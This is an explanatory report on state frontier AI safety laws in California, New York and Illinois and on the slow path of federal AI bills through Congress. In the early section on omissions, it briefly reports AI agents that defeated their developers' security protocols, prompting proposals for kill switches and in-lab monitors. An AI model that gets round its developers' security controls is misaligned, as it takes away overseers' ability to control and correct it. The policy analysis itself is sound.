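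California and New York let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones only for incident reporting. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law, so the state's attorney general can still take action against a large developer. New York also requires developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government.

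Illinois's clause is broader but harder to satisfy. Compliance with a designated federal rule can count as compliance with the whole act, including the framework and the audit. But the federal rule must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, and comparable incident reporting.

A federal reporting rule with a 15-day deadline could qualify in California, whose own deadline is 15 days. It would probably not qualify in New York or Illinois, where the deadline is 72 hours. Even a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline would not qualify in Illinois if it did not require audits. For now, the clauses have little to apply to, because Congress has enacted no comparable duties.

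SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California preempts city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. It equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large developer, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals 0.6%. Total penalties could be larger if a court counted each misleading statement or missed report as a separate violation, and the statutes don't fully settle whether it should. For most developers, publicity from an attorney general's lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

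No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and nobody can enforce the other two laws until January. The lack of cases is weak evidence of whether companies are complying. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether California has received many reports or none. After SB 53 took effect, Mondaq found that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released an official reporting system and was offering only contact details. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law.

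The first official reports under these laws should come in 2027. Beginning on January 1, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymized totals. Because the law defines an incident narrowly, the total could be zero even if several serious failures had occurred. New York's first incident report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

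### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws licenses frontier models or requires government approval before a developer releases one. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not cover whether its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

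The laws also set no maximum level of risk. A developer whose own assessment found a substantial chance of catastrophe could still release the model if its framework allowed this and it described the assessment honestly. Supporters of stricter rules see this as the laws' central flaw. The best defense of omitting a limit is that regulators do not yet know how to measure such risks well enough to set one.

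None of the laws requires a company to be able to shut its models down. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required this, but CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it compared had kept the idea. The July incident revived it, and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols as part of the background to Newsom's recent actions. The order gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to California law, including a shutoff requirement and independent monitors inside the laboratories. It does not itself make companies install a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains, and the legislature would still have to enact the recommended changes.

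## How fast can a state pass an AI safety law?

A state legislature can pass an AI safety law in a few months. In Illinois, the final vote came less than three weeks after the sponsor put the AI text into the bill. But in each of the three states that have such a law, it took nearly two years to get from the first serious proposal to the first binding duties. Most of that time went to failed first attempts, negotiations with governors, and waiting for the late start dates that legislators chose.

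### How a legislative session works

A bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in one chamber, then do the same in the other. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The bill then goes to the governor. A legislature can act on a bill only while it is in session, and sessions can last from a few weeks to most of the year. Four states, including Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. In *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, therefore counted only 46 legislatures meeting in 2026. All 50 will meet in 2027.

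Most legislatures set deadlines for members to file bills, for committees to vote on them and for each chamber to send its bills to the other. A bill that misses a deadline usually cannot pass that year. But leaders can extend a deadline for a bill they want, so the deadlines mainly stop bills that leaders do not consider important. A sponsor who misses the filing deadline can also replace the text of a bill that is already moving through the legislature.

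In many states, a bill that stalls in the first year of a two-year legislative term can also continue in the second. Bills from 2026 will not carry over into 2027 in any of the five states below, because each will have a new legislature by then.

| | Regular session in 2027 | Governor's deadline | If a bill stalls in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 4 to about September 10 | About October 10 for bills passed at the end | Can continue in 2028 |
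| New York | January 6 to about mid-June | In practice, the end of the year | Can continue in 2028 |
| Illinois | January 13 to May 31, plus a short fall session | 60 days after receiving the bill | Can continue in 2028 |
| Texas | January 12 to May 31 | June 20 for bills passed at the end | Sponsor must refile for January 2029 |
| Utah | January 19 to March 5 | March 25 for bills passed at the end | Sponsor must refile for 2028 |

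State constitutions and standing rules set most of these dates, and the approximate ones are based on recent practice. Illinois can pass bills after May 31, but those bills need a three-fifths vote to take effect before the following June.

A special session can shorten the wait. In Texas, only the governor can call one, for up to 30 days, and the governor chooses the subjects. A Texas sponsor who misses the May deadline therefore waits more than a year and a half unless the governor calls a special session that includes the bill's subject.

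A signed law may not take effect for months. According to California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024), bills signed in the state usually take effect on the following January 1, while urgency measures take effect immediately. An urgency measure needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

### California needed two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener began with SB 294, a statement of intent from September 2023, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. His first full bill, SB 1047, followed on February 7, 2024. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the bill's main requirements for developers: they had to be able to shut a model down quickly, hire outside auditors, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable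 risk of critical harm.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, and eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it, as The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) recounts. Wiener made large concessions in August. He gave up a proposed state regulator, reduced the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The legislature passed the bill on August 29, after ten amended versions, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

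When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California Legislature analysis that quotes his veto message. He then appointed a group of experts to supply that analysis. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against the bill. Even so, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found the group's draft principles surprisingly close to SB 1047.

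Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. For its first six months it was mostly a whistleblower bill, and the Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. The experts published their final report in June. On July 8 Wiener added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, and announced that the bill would create no new liability for harm. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Assembly suspended several procedural rules in September and passed the bill 59–7. The Senate accepted the changes 29–8 on September 13, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

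The main provisions of SB 53 spent only 67 days in the legislature, and the Senate's committees had examined only the narrower version. Legislators had already spent most of 2024 debating the same subject, which made this speed less reckless. The expert report also made it easier for Newsom to sign. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025), presents the law as building on the report he had called for. But SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047, and nobody can say whether he would have signed it without the report.

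### New York passed its bill in 99 days, then renegotiated it

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453*. *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval* (Miller, 2025) describes the bill as modeled on SB 1047.

Less than two weeks before New York's session was due to end, the Senate version of the RAISE Act was still in its first committee. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk to AI researchers, Bores (2025) said this was normal because the legislature leaves most of its work to the end. He said he had once passed a state bill in four weeks but did not recommend that for AI policy. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the final text of the Senate bill June 10, and the legislature finished passing it on June 12. Dozens of other bills ran out of time when the legislature adjourned the following week, according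 to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025).

The governor then took almost twice as long as the legislature had. In New York, the deadline for signing a bill runs from the day the legislature delivers it to the governor, often months after passing it. The governor can use that time to negotiate "chapter amendments". She signs the original bill in return for a promise from legislative leaders to pass a second one that changes it. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), Governor Hochul agrees to sign rather than veto only if lawmakers revise the bill as she asks.

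Hochul first offered to replace the RAISE Act with nearly the same text as SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new state office, among other things, and she signed the bill on December 19, 2025. She wrote in her memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

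The rewrite also delayed the law. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025) notes that the version passed in June would have taken effect 90 days after signature, in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, repealed the 2025 wording entirely, so the law that will bind developers is mostly different from the one legislators debated that spring.

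### Illinois failed in 2025 and succeeded in 2026

State representative Daniel Didech filed Illinois's first bill of this kind on February 7, 2025. The bill, *HB3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would have required a published safety protocol, a risk report at least every 90 days and an outside audit every year. A committee approved it 7–4, but it missed an April deadline. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed it, saying it would be hard to comply with and could expose trade secrets. The bill never reached a floor vote, so Bores's claim that summer that Illinois had been "really close" seems overstated.

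In February 2026 two Illinois legislators filed bills that closely followed California's new law. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) was filed in the House, and Mary Edly-Allen filed Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) in the Senate. Both included a plan for a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. The Senate's leaders extended the committee deadline for SB3312 three times.

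Neither bill became the law. Edly-Allen used SB 315 instead, a placeholder that had sat idle since April 2025. It had already cleared a Senate committee and its second reading, so it needed only amendments and a final Senate vote before it could cross to the House. The rest of the history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* is very compressed:

- **May 7, 2026:** Senate leaders revive the placeholder.
- **May 11:** Edly-Allen files the AI text as an amendment.
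- **May 21:** The Senate passes the bill 52–5.
- **May 25:** The House votes 66–29 to suspend one of its procedural rules.
- **May 26:** A House committee approves the bill 12–0.
- **May 27:** The House passes it 110–0.
- **May 29:** A member withdraws a motion to reconsider, which completes passage.

Governor JB Pritzker received the bill on June 26 and signed it on July 6.

The bill passed eighteen days after its text appeared, but it had received more scrutiny than that suggests. OpenAI had testified before a Senate committee on the subject in April, and most of the wording had already been through two other legislatures. The audit requirement, the newest part of the law, probably received the least scrutiny. It does not appear in the official summary of Edly-Allen's February bill, and neither California nor New York had enacted one.

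### How long each law took

Whether a state can act within one year depends on where the count starts and which step ends it. The table gives the months from a bill's introduction to each later step. For California and Illinois, it gives two counts, one starting with the successful effort and one with the first full bill that failed.

| | Bill introduced | Months to final passage | Months to signature | Months to first duties |
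|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | 6.7 | Vetoed after 7.7 | None |
| California SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 22.8 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Illinois SB 315, counted from SB 3312 | February 3, 2026 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Illinois SB 315, counted from HB 3506 | February 7, 2025 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 22.8 |

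Every legislature that passed an AI safety bill did so within nine months of starting on it. But counting failed bills, no state got from its first full bill to binding duties in less than 21 months. New York had no failed bill of its own, but it borrowed from California's failed bill. Counting from the earlier SB 294 would add about five months to California's total.

Much of the similarity between the three totals, all 22 or 23 months, comes from the calendar. Sponsors tend to file bills early in the year and laws tend to take effect on January 1, so the time between the two is usually a little under a whole number of years.

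The 10.9-month figure for Illinois also makes that law look faster than it is. Its framework and audit duties do not take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is almost 23 months after Edly-Allen's bill and almost three years after Didech's.

Legislators chose these start dates, and a state could choose earlier ones, though some delay is useful. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out that the later audit date gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise the law requires. This reason for delay is much weaker for publishing a safety framework, which the leading companies already do in California.

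### What sponsors gave up

The sponsors of all three laws began with stricter proposals. California gave up the most. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown duty, mandatory audit and ban on releasing a dangerous model. CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

In New York, the sponsors dropped audits and whistleblower protections before the June vote. Bores's office thought state labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. The negotiations with Hochul then removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and changed the test for which companies the law covers from the cost of training a model to the company's revenue. City & State New York notes that many AI developers have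 raised large sums but earn little, and that the original test would have covered Chinese companies whose revenue is generally lower.

These concessions did not make the legislatures faster, but they mattered when the bills reached the governors. SB 1047 passed in less than seven months with its shutdown and audit duties intact, and the original RAISE Act passed in just over three with its ban on unsafe releases. In New York, the concessions led the governor to sign a bill she had threatened to veto. In California, Wiener's August concessions did not prevent a veto of SB 1047, and he got a signature only a year later, on a much lighter bill.

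A strict provision does not necessarily stop a bill from passing, as the audit requirement in Illinois's AI bill shows. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, told a committee on May 20 that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Senate passed the bill with the audits the next day. The sponsors postponed the audits by a year but did not have to remove them.

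### The bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, as Illinois does. In mid-2026 CSIS judged the bill far from final approval and thought its audit requirement might fail, as California's did. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is milder and leaves outside evaluation optional. An earlier Massachusetts bill, which Senator Barry Finegold introduced in 2025, was much stricter. Bores described it as almost an exact copy of SB 1047.

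Unless they pass in the next few weeks, both bills will lapse when the current legislatures' terms end around the new year. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in 2027, and the months already spent on them would have gone to another failed first attempt.

Divided government may help explain Michigan's delay, since Republicans have controlled its House this term and Democrats its Senate. But it cannot explain the delay in Massachusetts, where Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both chambers. Even a mild bill in a state that one party controls can stall if the leaders spend their time on other things.

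### What makes quick passage more likely

The governor's position looks like the best predictor of how fast a state can pass an AI safety law. Legislatures in California and New York passed AI safety bills comfortably, but objections from Governors Newsom and Hochul then delayed the policy for months. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker signed the bill ten days after it reached him. A sponsor who knows in advance what the governor will accept can avoid a year of rewriting. California's expert group helped make that possible.

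Industry acceptance probably matters mainly because governors listen to companies. In June 2025 Bores said that trade associations opposed the RAISE Act and that many large companies were privately resisting it, yet it passed both chambers within weeks. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting Illinois's bill. OpenAI described the matching state laws as "reverse federalism", a way for states to create a national standard. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois lawmakers to take this approach. A third law that closely matches the first two requires little more of companies. Companies that welcomed it might still oppose a stricter one.

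Copying another bill's text saves drafting time and gives nervous legislators a precedent, but it does not guarantee passage. Illinois's HB 4799 took its contents from SB 53 and never left the House Rules Committee. Copying a law that companies already obey seems to help. Massachusetts got no such benefit from copying SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed.

Single-party control is the hardest feature to assess. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states that enacted laws, but also in California when SB 1047 failed and in Illinois when HB 3506 did. They did not need a party-line vote to pass any of the successful bills. Bores says in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that most Republicans in New York's legislature voted for his bill. In Illinois, the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored the bill. Control may matter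 more for procedure. The Illinois House voted unanimously for the bill, but two days earlier 29 members had voted against suspending the rule that was blocking it.

These conclusions rest on three laws and a few failures, and the cases are not independent. New York and Illinois copied California, and companies accepted the Illinois bill partly because they already had to comply with SB 53. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a willing governor from that of a weak bill or a friendly industry. A broader count is less encouraging, since Bores's 2025 talk listed AI safety bills in eight states, but only California and New York enacted safety duties for frontier developers that year.

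There is even less evidence about Republican states. Texas was the only one on Bores's list. Its bill originally covered frontier models, but legislators removed that part before the bill became law.

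## Why does Congress seldom pass a law of this kind in one year?

A bill can fail at more points in Congress than in a state legislature, and at several of them a few people can stop it without a vote. Congress enacts about 2% of the bills its members introduce, and few of those in the year they first appear. It can act within weeks when leaders of both parties want the same narrow law. Broad bills on technology have usually run into disputes over state law and then run out of time.

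### Committees

When a member of the House introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to every committee whose subject it touches. Each committee's chair may call a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. A chair does not have to do either, and most bills go no further than this stage.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and worker training as well as safety rules for the largest models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, and a delay in any of them could have held up the rest of the bill. An earlier package that Obernolte introduced with Representative Lieu in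 April had the same problem, and PYMNTS (2026) described it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split their draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handles its subject.

Most of the bills belonged to the House Science Committee, which moved quickly. Its own record lists ten approved AI bills, and Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, dates the markup to June 25, whereas Saxena says the committee approved eleven in July. Some of the ten were older than the draft. No bill received more than one vote against it.

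The bills also dealt with the easy part of the subject. They would pay for research and training, and would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines and collect reports of flaws that companies chose to submit. None would impose a duty on an AI developer. The most important one would write CAISI, the government's voluntary testing center, into law, but members put off settling how much money it should get. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorized $20 million a year for the center. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and said the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. At the same markup, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about their effects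 on nearby communities.

The safety rules went to a different committee. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to Science. Both sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted when the draft came out that neither has a leadership role there, so they could not schedule a hearing themselves, only ask for one.

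### The House floor

After a House committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders control whether and when the full House votes on it. They can bring up a popular bill under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and rules out floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting to support the bill. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee proposes terms for the debate, the House votes on those terms, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. If the leaders refuse to hold a vote, 218 members can force one by signing a discharge petition, but sponsors seldom collect enough signatures.

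The science bills were still pending in mid-September. In *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) reported that Congress was debating AI regulation with no vote expected soon. The next day, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. The pieces could then be recombined into one bill in time for a December floor vote.

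Neither the hearing nor the vote appears to have happened by December 5. The FRONTIER Act had gained supporters, with 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the bill, no longer agreed on what it should say. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Trahan outlined her rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in place, on November 19 but had not released the text a week later. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, and she might go ahead without him.

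Obernolte still hoped that House Republicans would pass the summer's bill before they lost their majority, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a second-hand report in a Russian business newspaper. The election made passage much less likely. In September, Democrats in the minority had good reason to want any vote they could get, but by late November they could expect a bill closer to their own views if they waited six weeks. One exception was Lieu, who wanted the House to pass his AI Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. However, his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

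### The Senate and the president

The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. In June 2024, supporters tried to pass the DEFIANCE Act this way, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected, and the bill failed that day (Axios, 2024). The Senate passed it the following month, but the House never voted on it.

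If a senator keeps objecting, the majority leader has to seek cloture, a vote to end debate that needs 60 of the 100 senators. The vote normally comes two days after the leader asks for it, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow. Opponents can force this process twice, once before the Senate takes up the bill and again before it votes on passage. A contested bill can therefore occupy the Senate for a week or more. Leaders have nominations and spending bills to get through, so they may not bring up a bill even if it has 60 votes.

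The two chambers must then pass identical text. They can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to negotiate. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Congress adjourns during those ten days, the president can kill the bill by leaving it unsigned.

A bill can have good odds at every stage and still be likely to fail. Suppose it has a 70% chance of getting through each of six stages: committee and floor in the House, committee and floor in the Senate, agreement between the chambers, and the president. Its chance of getting through all six is about 12%, or 53% if the chance at each stage is 90%. In practice the stages are not independent, because a bill that the president and both parties' leaders want tends to pass all of them. A sponsor therefore gains a lot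 from getting those few people to agree early.

### What happens on January 3

Every unfinished bill dies when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it needs a new referral and new votes.

The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills on September 11, 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). One of them was the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power. Axios (2024) noted that it was then ready for a floor vote in both chambers, but that Congress ended less than four months later without enacting it. The committee approved it again in June 2026, along with three other bills with the same names as in 2024. If the House doesn't vote on them before the current Congress ends on January 3, the committee will have to approve them a third time.

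A 2024 bill to give CAISI's predecessor a basis in law failed despite broad support. Encode, an advocacy group, counted more than 60 organizations that backed it, including OpenAI and Google. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, wrote that "all AI legislative efforts failed" in that Congress. This slightly overstates the case, since the annual defense bill included some provisions on military AI, but every broad AI bill did fail.

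A bill that members introduce in January 2027 will be in a better position, because it can continue into 2028.

### How often bills become law

The Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 laws from roughly 16,000 bills, a rate of 1.7%. The Congress before it enacted 365 laws from about 15,000 bills, a rate of 2.4%. These rates understate the chances of a serious bill, because members introduce many bills only to make a point and Congress often enacts the text of one bill inside another.

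The timing of those laws is more discouraging for anyone who needs a result within a year. Only 34 of the 274 dated from 2023, slightly more than the 27 that Bores counted. Congress passed the rest in the second year, many in its last weeks. The year 2023 was unusually unproductive, but it resembled 2027 in that the president's opponents had just taken control of the House.

Comprehensive privacy bills are a closer comparison than the average bill, because they too would have set national rules for technology companies and overridden state laws. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared the Energy and Commerce Committee 53–2 in July 2022, four weeks after its introduction, but it never reached the House floor. After the committee vote, Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that the bill would give Californians less protection than their own state's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired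 the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

In April 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, agreed on a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. Civil rights groups turned against it after a revision removed its protections against discrimination. House Republican leaders also objected, partly because it let individuals sue companies. Rodgers canceled the markup on June 27, minutes before it was due to start.

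Two bills are a small sample, but the FRONTIER Act shares their main difficulty. Companies have a reason to support a national standard that overrides state law, but members of Congress from states with stronger laws have a reason to block it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft quickly drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

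### Laws that passed quickly

| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Introduced June 21, 2022 | Cleared a House committee, then died in January 2023 | Never enacted |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Draft released April 7, 2024 | Markup canceled; died in January 2025 | Never enacted |
| TikTok divestiture law | Introduced March 5, 2024 | Signed April 24, 2024 | 50 days |
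| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Introduced June 18, 2024, and again January 16, 2025 | Signed May 19, 2025 | 11 months, or 4 from the second introduction |
| Energy permitting bill | Unveiled September 2026 | Passed both chambers by December 1, 2026 | Within 3 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In committee on December 5, 2026 | More than 4 months so far |

The TikTok law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Its sponsors had worked on the text for months before they introduced it, and President Biden said he would sign it. The Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified briefing and approved the bill 50–0, two days after its introduction. The House passed it 352–65 the following week.

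The bill then stalled in the Senate for more than a month. House leaders revived it by giving ByteDance more time to sell and attaching the bill to military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which most senators were unwilling to delay. But when the deadline for a sale arrived in January 2025, President Trump postponed enforcement, and he kept postponing it for about a year.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024, but the bill died because the House did not vote in time. The House passed it 409–2 on the second attempt. By then its lead sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, chaired the committee that handled it. The first lady campaigned for it, and Meta and other large platforms supported it.

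Congress can also pass a long and contested law in a few weeks, as it did with the permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act loosens environmental review for energy and other projects and makes data centers pay for the extra electricity capacity they need. Senators negotiated the text privately, and the Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to take it up. Senators put the text into a bill that had already passed the House, so the House needed only to accept the Senate's version. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) reports that, after a procedural vote of 213–210, the House accepted that version on December 1, with 46 Democrats joining most Republicans.

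The final text of the Senate permitting package reached the House without the usual hearings and markups, and Representative Jim McGovern complained that members had to "take it or leave it" (Neenan, 2026, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). But Congress had already held 18 hearings on permitting, with 81 witnesses, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*.

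In all three cases, the leaders who controlled the floor wanted the bill, and negotiators had mostly settled the text before it came up for a vote. Two of the three were also included in a bill that was already advancing. The frontier safety bills have none of these advantages yet, though some of their provisions might. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. A bill that was limited to those duties and did not try to settle the argument over state law would resemble the TAKE IT DOWN Act more than the privacy bills.

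### Must-pass bills and reconciliation

Few bills get their own floor time, so sponsors try to attach theirs to one that will pass anyway. The best known of these must-pass bills is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version passed in December 2025 included rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. In late 2026, members were trying to use the next version to limit chip exports, with support from the House leaders of both parties.

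Spending bills offer a similar chance. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) describes a package that the House passed 217–214 in February 2026 to end a partial government shutdown. Its AI provisions mostly directed federal agencies to study AI or report on their own use of it. Such provisions are easy to attach because hardly anyone objects to them.

A duty on private companies is harder to attach to a must-pass bill. The leaders of both parties and of the relevant committees negotiate the final text, and any of them may insist on dropping a provision that could cost votes. Margins can be narrow. The House passed its version of the latest defense bill by only 216–212, according to the Office of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise's *Scalise's Summer Update* (2026). Supporters of preemption have also tried to use must-pass bills.

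Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, avoiding the 60-vote threshold for ending debate. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which does not need the president's signature and instructs committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot block it by refusing to end debate. In 2026, House Republicans began this process to fund immigration enforcement. They adopted the budget resolution 215–211 and passed the funding bill 214–212, with no Democratic votes for either.

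The Byrd rule keeps most other policy out of such bills. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy. The Senate's parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

A requirement to publish a safety framework would almost certainly fail this test, because it has no real effect on the budget. Adding fines would not help much, since the revenue would be incidental to the requirement. Congress could use reconciliation to give CAISI more money, and it might be able to attach conditions to a grant, but it could not use it to set general rules for developers. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill.

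### The Congress that opens in January

Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If they all support a safety bill, they can pass it in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans if every member voted. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote threshold, but that would help little while Trump is president, because he could still veto a bill he opposed, and a bill he supported would probably attract four Republican senators anyway.

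The majority will also have to choose among its own bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Cantwell has proposed a framework based on incident reporting. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and Trahan is rewriting her own bill. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

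New chairs will decide which of these bills get hearings. Representative Frank Pallone is in line to lead Energy and Commerce (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Representative Zoe Lofgren is set to lead Science and has named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion. She told FedScoop that politics might make AI harder than the other two (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). Both chairs will also have investigations to run. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many planned inquiries into technology companies, and hearings on those will compete with bills for the time of the same members and staff.

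Some Democrats would like a single select panel to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic nominee for Speaker, would not rule it out in October. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 he lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A select panel might not save much time, because most can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, so existing committee chairs would keep their power over legislation.

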